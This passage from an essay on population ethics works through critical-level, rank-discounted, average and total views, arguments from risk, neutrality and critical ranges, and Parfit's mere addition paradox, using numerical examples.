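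**The restricted critical-level view**, which Blackorby and colleagues introduced, uses three formulas:

- If average welfare is above c, add up w − c for everyone, as usual.
- If average welfare is above 0 but no higher than c, divide it by c and subtract 1.
- If average welfare is 0 or below, take total welfare and subtract 1.

Any population in a higher tier beats any population in a lower one, so no population with a negative average can beat one with a positive average. But the choice between helping the first child and having a second again depends on how well Euclid lived. With c = 2, if Euclid lived at 10, helping the first child scores 15 and having a second scores 14. If he lived at −14, the scores are −4 and −3, so it is better to have the second child. The view also avoids the sadistic conclusion only when that conclusion compares whole populations. With c = 30, A with one extra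 person at −10 and A with two extra people at 5 are both in the top tier and still score 4,960 and 4,950, so adding the person at −10 is still better. Blackorby and colleagues say that if they had to choose, they would keep separability and accept the sadistic conclusion. They suspect that people making real decisions will have to act as if separability were true anyway, because nobody knows enough about everyone else who will ever live.

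**Rank-discounted views** come from the economists Geir Asheim and Stéphane Zuber. They line people up from worst off to best off and give each person less weight than the one before:

V(X) = β(w₍₁₎ − c) + β²(w₍₂₎ − c) + β³(w₍₃₎ − c) + …

Here w₍₁₎ is the welfare of the worst-off person, w₍₂₎ that of the next, and β is a number between 0 and 1. The general version first applies a function such as g to welfare. *Utilitarianism on the front lines* (2022) lists the conditions that characterise the family, which replace separability with separate conditions for the best off and the worst off. It follows from the formula that, when comparing two outcomes, we can always ignore unaffected people who are worse off than everyone else, but can ignore unaffected people who are better off than everyone else only if the outcomes have the same number of people.

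With c = 0 and β = 0.99, A scores about 5,021, A+ 4,348, B 5,573 and Z 99. A population at 1 can never score more than 99, however large it is, so the repugnant conclusion does not follow. A+ is worse than A, but if the same newcomers at 40 join a hundred people at 20, the score rises from 1,255 to 2,174. An egalitarian might want the value of adding people to depend in this way on how well off the others are, but separability forbids it.

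The view has serious drawbacks, though. For n people who are all at the same positive level w, the critical level is w × (1 − βⁿ). For A this is about 50.7. For a thousand people at 80 it is 79.997, so it would be bad to add someone at 79. The view also implies the form of the sadistic conclusion that concerns additions. Adding one person at −1 to A lowers the score to about 4,970, while adding a thousand people at 1 lowers it to about 99, because they take up the first thousand ranks. The view doesn't fully escape the Egyptology objection either. Suppose again that a couple could have a child at 50 when the 100 people now alive are at 60. Having the child is better if a hundred Egyptians lived at 20, and worse if they lived at 70.

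**Sakamoto's own rankings** avoid both the repugnant and the sadistic conclusions, including the form that concerns additions, while keeping anonymity, strong Pareto and a preference for equality. One of them scores a population by

V(X) = F(g(w₁) + … + g(wₙ)) + G(X)

where F rises towards an upper limit that it never reaches and G(X) is the geometric mean of everyone's welfare (the nth root of the product), or zero if anyone is at zero or below. For a concrete case, let F be the arctangent function, which never exceeds 1.58, and let g(w) = w. A then scores about 81.6 and Z about 2.6, however many more people we add to Z.

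Sakamoto objects that, on this ranking, one additional person at welfare zero can ruin a "galactic utopia" of trillions. That person makes the geometric mean zero, so the utopia's score falls below 1.58, while a world containing only one person at welfare 1 scores about 1.79. The ranking therefore implies that one barely worthwhile life is better than trillions of wonderful lives and one neutral one.

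Sakamoto gives up continuity in another ranking, which first minimises the badness of lives below zero and uses good lives only to break ties. One slightly bad life then outweighs any improvement to any number of happy people. In a third ranking, we add people as well off as the smaller population's best-off member until the two populations are the same size, then compare them from the worst-off person upwards. The critical level is then the welfare of the best-off person who ever lives, so adding anyone worse off than that person makes things worse. Sakamoto concludes that such rankings avoid the two conclusions only superficially. That seems right, and it supports separability, but only indirectly, since a better non-separable ranking might exist. It is less clear how much this matters for decisions, because Tarsney and Thomas argue that the actual number of unaffected people may be large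 enough for separable and non-separable views to agree in practice.

### Arguments from risk

Risk provides an argument for separability that doesn't depend on intuitions about Egyptians or distant colonies. In the earlier example, the average view implies that A is better than A+, but that A+ with the 800 people at 20 is better than A with them. Now suppose a coin toss determines what happens.

| | Heads | Tails |
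|---|---|---|
| Prospect P | A (average 80) | A+ with the 800 (average 28) |
| Prospect Q | A+ (average 60) | A with the 800 (average 26.7) |

On the average view, P turns out better than Q whichever way the coin lands, so P must be better. But nobody has any stake in the choice, because each person's chances are the same under P and Q. The original hundred are certain to live at 80, the hundred newcomers have an even chance of living at 40, and the 800 have an even chance of living at 20.

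The same construction works against any complete ranking that violates separability. Lederman, Tarsney and Spears (2024), in *What Forms for Incomplete Population Ethics Does Social Expected Multi-Utility Permit?*, use it to derive separability from a condition they call Personal Good. Under this condition, two prospects are equally good if each possible person has the same chance of existing in both, and the same chance of each welfare level if they exist. A prospect is better if it improves some people's chances of higher welfare and leaves everyone else's as they were.

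Egalitarians have a reason to reject Personal Good, as an example from the economist Roger Myerson (1981) illustrates. Suppose two people each have an even chance of a life at welfare level 1 or 0. In one prospect they get the same level, and in the other exactly one of them gets 1. Each person's chances are the same in both prospects, but only the second is certain to produce inequality, so an egalitarian may well think it worse.

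*Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber, 2023) therefore relies on a narrower principle. It illustrates the principle with an example that first appeared in *Ex Post Average Utilitarianism Can Be Worse for All Affected* (2023). Bob is certain to exist. Ann exists only if the coin lands heads, and her welfare is 1 whatever we choose.

| | Heads | Tails | Expected average | Expected total |
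|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect F | Ann 1, Bob 1 | Bob 7 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Prospect G | Ann 1, Bob 9 | Bob 1 | 3 | 5.5 |

The choice affects only Bob, who has an even chance of 1 or 7 under F and an even chance of 1 or 9 under G, so G is better for him. The total view ranks G higher. So does every critical-level view, because the expected number of people is 1.5 in both prospects and the critical level therefore subtracts the same amount from each. The average view ranks F higher. Under G, Bob gets 9 when Ann exists with 1, so the average is 5. Under F, he gets 7 when nobody else exists, so the average is 7. Every life in the example is worth living, so a defender of the average view cannot avoid this result by treating lives below zero differently.

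The principle behind the example applies only if three things are true:

- Everyone exists in the same circumstances under both prospects.
- Those who might not exist have one fixed level of welfare whenever they do, and it is the same under both.
- By reshuffling the equally likely circumstances in the same way for everyone who is certain to exist, we can make each of those people at least as well off under one prospect as under the other.

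If so, that prospect is at least as good, and it is better if someone is better off after the reshuffling. The principle never requires comparing existing with not existing. It also does not settle Myerson's case, because matching the two prospects there would require a different reshuffling for each person.

Gustafsson and colleagues combine this principle with completeness for outcomes without risk, anonymity, continuity, and the requirement that a prospect is better if it turns out better whatever happens. They also assume that there is some level c such that, if everyone is at c, adding another person at c is neutral. This last condition doesn't presuppose a fixed critical level, since the average view meets it at every level. They prove that these assumptions require ranking prospects by the expected value of the sum of g(w) − g(c), and so derive both separability and a constant critical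 level.

Spears and Zuber (2021), in *Foundations of Utilitarianism under Risk and Variable Population*, derive the same formula in three other ways. The most distinctive starts from the premise that it is better if the people who are more likely to exist are those who would have better lives. Suppose one possible person would have welfare 2 and another welfare 1, and we can give one of them a 1/2 chance of existing and the other a 1/4 chance. It seems better to give the larger chance to the person who would have welfare 2. But on a rival egalitarian theory that Spears and Zuber take from the economist Marc Fleurbaey, this can be worse, because that person might then exist alongside a third person with welfare 1, creating inequality.

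Spears and Zuber also find that separability does not settle how to handle risk. Suppose we give each life a score, multiply the scores together and maximise the expected product. When there is no risk, this ranks outcomes the same way as adding up the logarithms of the scores, so it is separable. But if every life has a score of 2, ten people for certain are worth 1,024, while an even chance of five or fifteen people is worth 16,400. To exclude such rules, Spears and Zuber add the assumption that if everyone has the same welfare, a certain population is exactly as good as a gamble with the same expected size. Someone who would much rather avoid a small chance of a tiny future population can reject this assumption without giving up separability.

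A critic of the argument from Ann and Bob could reject any of several premises, most obviously the judgement that G is better than F. Under F, Ann and Bob are equally well off if both exist, whereas under G Bob may be eight units better off than Ann. In *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*, an earlier version of their paper, Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber acknowledge that an egalitarian might accept a worse prospect for Bob for the sake of equality. They list rank-discounted views among those that favour F, but these views do so only if β is below 0.75, and with β = 0.99 they favour G.

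An egalitarian can give this reply, but a defender of the average view cannot. On the average view, how welfare is distributed among a fixed group of people does not matter, and F ranks higher only because of how many people share the world with Bob when he is lucky. The egalitarian still has to accept that moving from G to F worsens Bob's chances and improves nobody's. The theorem's premises together imply that Myerson's two prospects are equally good, though no single premise does, so an egalitarian who prefers the equal one must give up at least one premise.

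A critic can also reject completeness. Some philosophers hold that the critical level is vague or spans a range, so that many populations of different sizes are neither better than, worse than, nor equally as good as each other. Gustafsson and colleagues reply that people with such incomplete rankings can be exploited through a series of trades. They also object that, if different-sized populations were incomparable, we could not say that limiting climate change is better than letting temperatures soar, because different people would exist. That objection works against refusing all comparisons between populations of different sizes, but it is much weaker against refusing only the close ones.

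Lederman and colleagues have a more direct argument. Even without completeness across population sizes, their premises imply separability, but they allow a set of critical levels instead of a single one. To narrow the set to one level, they consider three possible people, A, B and C, who would all live at 50. In the first lottery, a coin toss determines whether all three exist or only A. In the second, it determines whether A exists with B or with C. Each person has the same chances in both lotteries, so by Personal Good the lotteries are equally good, and slightly raising someone's welfare in the first would make it better than the second. But if a population of two at 50 is not comparable with a population of one or three at about 50, no possible result of the better lottery is at least as good as any possible result of the worse one. They think that this cannot happen. Anyone who believes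 in a range of critical levels that includes 50 must accept that it can, or deny that the original lotteries are equally good.

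## Arguments about adding worse-off people at no cost to anyone

The theorems do not determine whether the critical level is above or below 40, so philosophers have also argued directly about whether A+ is better than A. A separate question is whether it would then be good to transfer welfare from the people at 80 to the people at 40, as in B.

### Arguments that A+ is at least as good

Parfit judged that A+ is not worse than A. The newcomers have lives worth living and take nothing from anyone. According to Futility Closet's *The Mere Addition Paradox* (2013), Parfit also assumed that the two groups do not know of each other, so there is no social injustice between them. Nobody seems to have grounds to regret that the newcomers exist.

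The general claim behind this judgement is the mere addition principle, that a mere addition never makes an outcome worse. Spears and Stefánsson (2021), in *Calibrating variable-value population ethics*, also give a formal version, in which the larger population is at least as good as the smaller one. The two versions are equivalent if every pair of populations can be ranked. If not, the informal version allows A and A+ to be incomparable, which the formal version rules out.

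*In Defence of Repugnance* (Huemer 2008) defends a similar principle that is harder to reject. It concerns "benign addition", in which the people who exist anyway also gain. Suppose the original hundred rise from 80 to 81 when the hundred at 40 join them. Huemer thinks this must be better than A, because we should favour an outcome that everyone who would exist in either outcome would rationally prefer out of self-interest. The original hundred would rather have 81 than 80, and the newcomers would rather live at 40 than not live at all. Someone who counts only people who exist in both outcomes has to agree, since all of those people gain.

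A high critical level conflicts with benign addition. With c = 60, the enlarged population scores 100 and A scores 2,000. The original hundred would have to gain 20 each for the two outcomes to be equally good, and 40 each on the average view. Benign addition rules out every critical level above zero, because enough newcomers with positive welfare below that level would outweigh a small gain to everyone else. It also supports Parfit's judgement that A+ is not worse than A. If A+ were worse, by continuity it would still be worse after a tiny gain to the original hundred, which would contradict benign addition.

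One might object that the newcomers can't prefer existing to not existing, because if existing were better for them, not existing would have been worse for them, and nothing can be worse for someone who never exists. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, replies that the comparison holds only where the person exists. In A+, each newcomer's life is better for them than non-existence, but there are no newcomers in A for whom A could be worse.

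This reply seems right, but it doesn't settle the main disagreement. Defenders of a positive critical level agree that a life at 40 is good for the person living it. They deny that adding something good for someone always makes the world better, and they have to deny this even when everyone involved would be glad of the addition.

### From the newcomers alone to the newcomers alongside A

Separability yields an argument for A+ that does not depend on anyone's gains. Suppose a world containing only the hundred people at 40 would be better than a world containing nobody. Adding the hundred people at 80 to both worlds produces A+ and A. Since the added people are unaffected, separability implies that the ranking stays the same, so A+ is better than A.

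The argument is valid, but its starting point requires a critical level, c, below 40. The hundred newcomers alone score 100 × (40 − c), which is positive only if c is less than 40. With c = 60 they score −2,000, and an empty world is better. Under separability, whether adding the newcomers makes things better or worse does not depend on who else exists, so someone convinced that A+ is worse than A can conclude that the newcomers alone would be worse than an empty world.

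Our reactions to an empty world are also a poor guide to the critical level. Broome points out in *Climate Change and Population Ethics* that many people who feel indifferent about adding people in general think that human extinction would be terrible. Someone may prefer the hundred people at 40 to an empty world only because they want humanity to exist.

A cleaner test is to add the hundred people to a large population already living at welfare level 40. This creates no inequality, leaves the average unchanged and does not involve extinction. If this addition is an improvement, separability implies that A+ is better than A.

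One reason to doubt that the addition is an improvement is that "worth living" can mean two things, which Cullity (2005) separates in *Weighing Lives*, a review of Broome's book of that name. A life may be worth continuing once it has begun and yet not be good enough to be worth starting. If so, the critical level is above the neutral level, though a further argument is needed to show that it is above 40.

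Huemer gives a reason to suspect that our standard for when it is good to add a new life is too high. Jon and Mary have two children and wonder whether to have a third, who would have a good life but leave the parents slightly worse off. A friend tells them it would be better not to. They have the child, Sally, anyway. Twenty years later, with Sally at the dinner table, the friend says it would have been better if she had never been born. The first remark sounds reasonable and the second outrageous, but they express the same claim in different tenses, so presumably both are true or both are false.

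In response to cases like this, the economist John Quiggin, who blogs as John Q, thinks it perfectly reasonable for parents to say both that they would have fewer children if they had their time again and that they regret none of the children they have. That may well describe Sally's parents, who love her in particular. It helps the friend less, because the friend was not speaking out of love. But part of our reaction to the friend is surely to the rudeness of the remark, so the case is only modest evidence for a low critical level.

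### Arguments that A+ is worse

An egalitarian may think A+ is worse than A because everyone in A is equally well off, while half the people in A+ have twice the welfare of the other half. The simple egalitarian view from the discussion of communities subtracts k for each unit of difference in welfare between each pair of people who share a community. If all 200 people in A+ belong to one community, there are 10,000 unequal pairs, each with a gap of 40. The newcomers add 4,000 units of welfare and the penalty is 400,000 × k, so A+ is worse than A if k is more than 0.01.

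Parfit assumes that the groups are unaware of each other, which removes much of what people dislike about inequality, such as domination, envy and unfair treatment. Some people still have less than others, and egalitarians usually object to this on behalf of those who have less. Here the objection would have to be that the worse-off people exist at all, and choosing A would do nothing for them. An egalitarian can think that sharing welfare more equally would improve A+ without thinking that A+ is worse than A.

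If the newcomers were at 120 instead of 40, the gap would still be 40, so the penalty for inequality would be the same. A reader who dislikes A+ but has no qualms about adding newcomers at 120 is probably objecting to something other than inequality.

The objection may be that A+ is a less flourishing world, with an average of 60 rather than 80. John Q (2023), in *Against the Repugnant Conclusion*, defends the average as the right standard for families and governments. John Q argues that a family deciding whether to have another child should compare how well its members would live if they had the child, counting the child equally, with how well they would live if they did not. If everyone in the smaller family would be better off than everyone in the larger one, the family should stay small. John Q concludes that we should want the society with the highest average.

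That conclusion is much broader than the family example supports, because the birth in that example makes every existing member of the family worse off, whereas nobody is made worse off in A+. One can agree that a family shouldn't have another child if that would make all its members worse off, and still think that a child who makes nobody worse off would be welcome.

John Q also argues from a "veil of ignorance", behind which we choose a society without knowing which of its members we will be. A gives us 80 for certain and A+ gives us an even chance of 80 or 40, so we would choose A. But this assumes that we will exist whichever we choose, so it leaves out the one thing A+ offers the newcomers, which is existence. Huemer thinks a similar mistake distorts many people's intuitions about population, because they ask which world they would rather live in and so ignore how many people get to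 live.

The average view has further implications that are hard to accept. Adding one person at −20 to A lowers the average to about 79, while adding the hundred at 40 lowers it to 60. The view therefore implies that it would be better to create one person with a miserable life than a hundred people with lives clearly worth living. Spears and Stefánsson imagine a professor in a rich country today, whose welfare is higher than that of about 97 per cent of people now alive. If the future is as long and prosperous as some people hope, the average person who ever lives will be better off than the professor, and the average view implies that it would have been better if the professor had not existed.

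Someone might care instead about the best things in life. Parfit considered a view he called perfectionism, on which losing one of the best things, such as Mozart's music, makes an outcome worse even if the change brings a great net benefit. This may count against Z, where nobody has an excellent life, but not against A+, where a hundred people still have one.

The usual reply to all these objections is that A+ is worse for nobody. Huemer attributes to the philosopher Jan Narveson the principle that one outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for someone. If this principle is true, A+ cannot be worse than A. But how plausible the principle is depends on whether existing can be better or worse for someone than not existing.

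- If it cannot, then creating ten billion people in constant agony is worse for nobody, and would count as an improvement if it slightly benefited the people who exist anyway. Huemer rightly treats this as a refutation.
- If it can, as Rabinowicz thinks, then the agony is worse for the people who suffer it and the principle avoids this problem. But then A+ is better for the newcomers and worse for nobody, which is a reason to think it better than A, not just no worse.

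### The intuition of neutrality

Many people think that adding the newcomers is neither good nor bad. Narveson wrote that we favour making people happy but are "neutral about making happy people". Broome calls this the intuition of neutrality. But almost everyone thinks it bad to create a person whose life will be full of suffering, and some think it good to create a person whose life will be superb. On this view, there is a wide *neutral range* of welfare levels between these extremes at which a new person makes the world neither better nor worse.

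One might explain the intuition by the fact that new people use scarce resources. Broome replies that existing people use scarce resources too, so the same reasoning would make us glad to be rid of them, yet we go to great lengths to keep them alive.

The problem is what "neither better nor worse" means. Suppose it means "equally good", and that 40 and 60 are both in the neutral range. Compare three outcomes.

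| | Existing person | New person |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 80 | never exists |
| Forty | 80 | 40 |
| Sixty | 79 | 60 |

1. Forty differs from Alone only by a neutral addition, so the two are equally good.
2. Forty and Sixty contain the same two people. In Sixty one of them loses 1 and the other, who is worse off, gains 20, so Sixty is better than Forty. It is therefore better than Alone.
3. Now lower the existing person in Alone from 80 to 79, which is worse. Adding someone at 60 is neutral, and the result is Sixty. So Sixty is worse than Alone.

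Sixty cannot be both better and worse than Alone. Broome also argues, more briefly, that if adding someone at 40 and adding the same person at 60 were both exactly as good as adding nobody, they would be as good as each other, which they plainly are not. So at most one welfare level, the critical level, can be neutral in the sense of "equally good".

To keep a whole range, we can say that Alone and Forty are *incomparable*, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Broome illustrates this with Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student who must choose between looking after his mother in France and leaving to fight with the Free French. Plausibly, neither choice is better. If they were equally good, a small improvement to one would settle the matter, but here it would not.

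This removes the contradiction, because Sixty can be better than Forty without being better than Alone. But Sixty can't be worse than Alone either. Sixty is better than Forty, so if Alone were better than Sixty, it would also be better than Forty, which we have denied.

Broome finds this unacceptable. Going from Alone to Sixty harms the existing person and adds someone whose existence is supposedly neutral, and a bad change combined with a neutral one should be bad overall. But here the new person's existence cancels the loss. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy".

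The losses can be much larger than one unit. Suppose the neutral range runs from 0 to 70, and everyone in A falls from 80 to 10 while 176 new people appear at 40. With a critical level of 0, this outcome scores 8,040 against A's 8,000, so we can't say that it is worse. Adding people can also keep a gain from counting as an improvement. If everyone in A rises from 80 to 90 and 100 new people appear at 40, a critical level of 70 gives the new outcome a score of −1,000 against A's 1,000, so we can't say that it is better.

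Broome's main example is climate change. He cites an estimate that it will be killing around seven million people a year by 2100 if emissions stay high. It will also change how many people are ever born, probably by a large number, since a few extra people now mean extra people in every later generation. If neutrality is greedy, this change in population could cancel the badness of the deaths, and climate change would probably be neither good nor bad. Broome thinks this absurd and gives up the intuition of neutrality. He allows that part of it may survive as a view about duty, on which a couple do nothing wrong by choosing not to have a child, even if having one would improve the world.

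### Whether greedy neutrality is acceptable

Rabinowicz thinks Broome's objection uses "neutral" in two senses. If a neutral change leaves the value of the world exactly as it was, it can't cancel a loss. But the intuition was only that adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse, which can leave the new outcome incomparable with the old. Neutrality in this weaker sense doesn't imply that we can ignore the addition when something else changes at the same time.

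Cullity gives an example that supports Rabinowicz on this point, although he does not use it that way. Suppose every level from 0 to 10 is neutral, neutral additions never cancel a loss, and exactly two of three possible people will exist.

| | Kim | Lee | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without Max | 10 | 1 | never exists |
| Without Lee | 1 | never exists | 10 |
| Without Kim | never exists | 10 | 1 |

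Only Kim exists both Without Max and Without Lee. Kim is at 10 Without Max and at 1 Without Lee, so Without Max is better. By the same reasoning, Without Lee is better than Without Kim because it is better for Max, and Without Kim is better than Without Max because it is better for Lee. These rankings form a cycle, even though each outcome has one person at 10 and one at 1. The example doesn't rely on adding up welfare. It shows that anyone who accepts transitivity and a neutral range has to accept that adding new people sometimes cancels losses.

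Broome and Rabinowicz agree about this, but Broome gives up the range and Rabinowicz accepts the greediness. Rabinowicz points out that Broome's theory has a similar feature. Broome thinks there is a single critical level but that its location is vague. If it might be anywhere from 0 to 70, it is indeterminate whether Sixty is better or worse than Alone, and just as indeterminate whether climate change is bad. Rabinowicz asks why that is any more credible than calling the outcomes incomparable. Broome can answer that he no longer claims that extra people are neutral, but his theory gives governments no more guidance than Rabinowicz's.

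Broome also objects that incomparability needs an explanation here. Sartre's student faces a clash between different values, whereas Forty simply contains more of the same value as Alone. Rabinowicz explains it by saying that one outcome is better than another if we ought to prefer it, and that two outcomes are "on a par", a kind of incomparability, if it is permissible to prefer either. Someone who welcomes new people only if their wellbeing is above 50 will prefer Sixty to Alone, while someone who sets the threshold at 65 will prefer Alone. If both attitudes are permissible, neither outcome is better.

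This does provide an explanation, but it depends on the claim that several thresholds are permissible. Rabinowicz thinks it would be dogmatic to insist on one. Someone convinced by benign addition will reply that a threshold of 65 is a mistake, because it can lead us to oppose changes that everyone involved would welcome.

Broome's remaining argument is that vagueness at the edges of the range would extend through all of it, so nothing in the middle would be incomparable. This assumes that if it is unclear whether one thing is better than another, it is also unclear whether the second is better than the first. Rabinowicz cites a counterexample from Erik Carlson. Two philosophers are equally good in every respect, except that one has greater rhetorical skill, and it is unclear whether rhetorical skill makes someone a better philosopher. It is then unclear whether the more rhetorically skilled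 philosopher is better, but clear that the other isn't. Similarly, it may be unclear whether adding a life near the top of the range makes the world better, but clear that it doesn't make the world worse.

### Critical ranges

A neutral range can be combined with separability. We score each population at every critical level in a fixed range. One population is at least as good as another if it scores at least as high at every level, and the two are incomparable if each scores higher at some level. Thornley shows in *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology* that separability requires the range to be the same for every population, just as it requires a single critical level to be the same.

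With a range from 0 to 30, A+ is better than A, because 40 is above the whole range. With a range from 50 to 70, A+ is worse. With a range from 0 to 70, they are incomparable, because A+ scores 4,000 higher than A at the bottom of the range and 3,000 lower at the top.

A wide range softens both the repugnant conclusion and the sadistic conclusion. On the range from 0 to 70, Z is neither better nor worse than A, and adding one person at −10 is neither better nor worse than adding two people at 5. But many people who reject the repugnant conclusion think that A is clearly better than Z, and on this view it isn't.

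Thornley sharpens Broome's worry about greediness. Adding 534 people at 40 to A gives a population that scores −15,020 at a critical level of 70, while a hundred people at −80 score −15,000. So a world with a hundred excellent lives and 534 decent ones is not better than a world that contains only a hundred dreadful lives. This holds even if the lives at 40 consist entirely of happiness. Similarly, a population of just 501 people at 40 is no worse than A and no better than the hundred at −80. Thornley's doctoral thesis, *Papers in Population Ethics* (2023), includes this work and compares such a population to "a Purgatory that is no worse than Heaven and no better than Hell".

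He also objects that the edges of the range fall in odd places. Suppose that a life's welfare is the number of hours of happiness in it, and that nothing bad ever happens to anyone. With a range from 0 to 70, no number of people with 69 hours each, even trillions, is better than one person with 71. A sharp break like this might make sense at the point where lives stop containing anything good, but the range's two edges can't both be there, so at least one must fall among lives that contain only happiness or only suffering.

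Thornley's last main objection is that critical-range views allow incomparability in too few cases. They rank any two populations of the same size, because whichever critical level in the range is used, it subtracts the same amount from both. Yet it seems hard to rank a turbulent life of great joys and miseries against a drab one of "Muzak and potatoes", and improving the drab life slightly, by adding ketchup to the potatoes, does not make the ranking clear. Thornley suggests that the imprecision is in how much good it takes to outweigh a given bad, both within lives and between them.

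These objections are much stronger against wide ranges than narrow ones, but a narrow range captures little of the intuition that adding people is neutral across a wide span of welfare. Rabinowicz mentions another way to keep a range. Perhaps there is a span of lives that are neither better nor worse *for the person living them* than non-existence, and only these are neutral additions. Any life worth living would then improve the world, so A+ would be better than A.

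### Ignoring hypothetical people

The objection to Sidgwick in John Q's January 2026 essay depends on distinguishing children who will actually be born, who count, from "hypothetical additional people", who don't. On this view, when parents consider having another child, that child counts as much as anyone in the outcome where it is born, but they need not give it any weight in the outcome where it isn't.

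Every step of this argument holds on the total view. A's total of 8,000 includes nothing for the hundred newcomers, because they don't exist in A. A+ ranks higher on the total view because of the value of their lives in A+, where they exist and, as John Q agrees, count equally. To prefer A, he must also divide the total by the number of people, and the point about hypothetical people doesn't justify that step.

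The philosopher Chris Bertram replied in the comments that there is no clear line between the children who will be born and hypothetical additional people, because whether any future child is born depends on policies and other choices. A child conceived a month later would be a different child, so a policy that changes when people meet, move or marry will eventually change who exists. Before a government chooses between two policies, everyone who would be born under either one is hypothetical in John Q's sense.

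John Q answered that the family is the best place to consider the question. That makes the line clearer, since the parents and older siblings exist either way and only one child's existence is in question. But he also wants to guide governments deciding whether to encourage larger families, and there the line is as blurred as Bertram says. In a later comment he wrote that the search for an ethical theory with sound axioms and no limits on its scope is "doomed to failure", and compared the repugnant conclusion to the impossibility theorems of voting theory. Bertram thinks that restricting utilitarianism to avoid its awkward implications is ad hoc, and that we should give up utilitarianism instead.

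John Q's account of where the total and average views disagree leaves out cases like A+. He says that if children benefit others and are on average as happy as everyone else, having more of them raises both the total and the average, so the dispute is about children who impose costs. But the people added in A+ impose no costs on anyone, and the two views disagree about adding them only because they would be worse off than the people already there.

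## Arguments that lead from adding people to lowering existing welfare

Adding the newcomers in A+ leaves the original hundred people no worse off than in A. Those hundred would be 15 units worse off in B than in A, and 79 units worse off in Z. Parfit's mere addition paradox links these cases and makes it hard to welcome A+ without welcoming B as well.

### The mere addition paradox

Parfit thinks that most of us hold three beliefs about such populations:

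- A+ is not worse than A.
- B is better than A+.
- B is worse than A.

These three beliefs can't all be true. If A is better than B, and B is better than A+, then by transitivity A is better than A+, which contradicts the first belief. Parfit finds it easiest to give up the belief that B is worse than A, though he is reluctant to give up any of the three.

| | Original hundred | Added hundred |
|---|---|---|
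| A | 80 | never exist |
| A+ | 80 | 40 |
| B | 65 | 65 |

The original hundred lose only in the move from A+ to B, where they lose 1,500 in all while the added hundred gain 2,500. The move from A to A+ adds people without making anyone worse off, and the move from A+ to B adds no one. So neither step requires weighing a loss to one person against the creation of another, although the conclusion that B is not worse than A does.

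This can look like a trick, because we accept the newcomers on the grounds that they harm nobody, and then each member of the original group loses 15 units. Parfit answers by starting from A+. He supposes that the world was like A+ in some past century, before anyone had crossed the Atlantic, with the worse-off group living in the Americas. Most of us would say it would not have been better if the people in the Americas had never existed. It is also hard to deny that the world would have improved if the two groups' welfare had then evened out at 65. Neither group was there first in this version, so neither can complain of having let the other in.

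Repeating the two steps lowers welfare towards the level in Z. We could add 200 people at 30 to the 200 people at 65 in B, then bring everyone to 50. The original people would lose 3,000 in total and the added people would gain 4,000, leaving 400 people at 50. Another round could leave 800 people at 36, and so on.

The paradox shows only that each population is *not worse* than the one before, so the last could still be worse than the first. Parfit (2016), in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, illustrates this with careers. Life as a fairly successful writer might be no worse for you than life as a doctor, which might be no worse than life as a slightly more successful writer. Yet the first writer's life is plainly worse than the second's. Arrhenius (2013), in *Repugnant Conclusion*, therefore adds the assumption that we can compare any two populations. "Not worse" then implies "at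 least as good", and it follows that B is better than A.

We can also reach Z in a single round. Add 19,900 people at welfare 0.5 to A, then bring everyone to 1. The original hundred lose 7,900 in total and the others gain 9,950. If the addition did not make things worse and the levelling made them better, Z is not worse than A. Huemer gets the full repugnant conclusion, that Z is better than A, by replacing mere addition with benign addition, in which the original hundred also rise from 80 to 81 when the newcomers join them. The enlarged population is then better than A, and Z is better than the enlarged population, because the hundred now lose 8,000 and the others gain 9,950.

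### The redistribution principle

Every version of the argument needs a principle that explains why levelling is an improvement. We can call this the redistribution principle. It holds that one outcome is better than another containing the same people if it has both more total welfare and a more equal distribution. Huemer, using Ng's term, calls it "non-anti-egalitarianism". He argues that since more total welfare is presumably good, the principle could be false only if spreading welfare more equally made things worse, which almost nobody believes.

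Parfit defends the step from A+ to B with a smaller case. Poor and Rich cannot communicate, and Poor is worse off through bad luck. You could give Rich a benefit or give Poor a larger one. Most people think it better to help Poor, partly because the benefit is larger and partly because Poor has less. Parfit says we could deny that B is better than A+ only if we cared more about a loss to the best off than about a greater gain to an equal number of worse-off people. He calls this view "Elitist" and expects most of us to reject it.

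The total view, the average view, critical-level views and their prioritarian versions all satisfy the redistribution principle, so they all rank B above A+.

The mere addition paradox does not assume separability. Everyone's welfare differs between A+ and B, so separability doesn't let us leave anyone out of that comparison. The comparison of A with A+ relies on the judgement that adding the newcomers doesn't make things worse, and separability doesn't settle whether that is true. A critical-level view with a critical level of 60 is separable, yet it blocks the paradox by ranking A+ below A.

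Giving up separability doesn't guarantee avoiding Z either. The egalitarian view that penalises gaps in welfare within a community is not separable, but it still leads to Z if everyone shares one community and the penalty k is 0.001. A then scores 8,000, A+ 11,600, B 13,000 and Z 20,000.

### Three claims about lowering existing welfare

It is easy to run together three different claims:

1. Z is better than A.
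2. It would be better if the people in A fell to Z's level of welfare and enough other people lived at that level too.
3. Someone ought to bring this about.

The repugnant conclusion is only the first claim, since Z need not include anyone from A. But anyone who accepts both the first claim and anonymity, the principle that only the number of people at each welfare level matters, must also accept the second claim.

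Suppose Z has two versions, each with 20,000 people at welfare 1. One includes the hundred people from A, and the other has a hundred strangers in their place. If the version with the strangers is better than A, and the two versions are equally good, then the version in which A's people have lost 79 units each is also better than A. To avoid this conclusion, we would have to say that it matters which hundred people are living at 1. That is hard to believe when we compare only the two versions, but easier when we remember that A was possible.

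The table shows how many newcomers each view requires before it ranks the loss to the original hundred as worthwhile.

| View | Original hundred fall from 80 to | Each newcomer's welfare | Newcomers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1 | 1 | 7,901 |
| Total | −20 | 1 | 10,001 |
| Critical level 30 | 31 | 31 | 4,901 |
| Critical level 30 | 1 | 80 | 159 |
| Average | 1 | 90 | 791 |

On the total view, lowering a hundred people's welfare from 80 to 1 reduces total welfare by 7,900, so adding 7,901 people at welfare 1 outweighs the loss. Even giving the original hundred lives with negative welfare would be better on this view if enough people at welfare 1 were added.

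A critical level limits the sacrifice. With c = 30, lowering all the existing people to 31 reduces their total welfare by 4,900, and each newcomer at 31 contributes 1, so it takes more than 4,900 newcomers to outweigh the loss. If the newcomers are at 30 or below, no number of them can make up for any loss.

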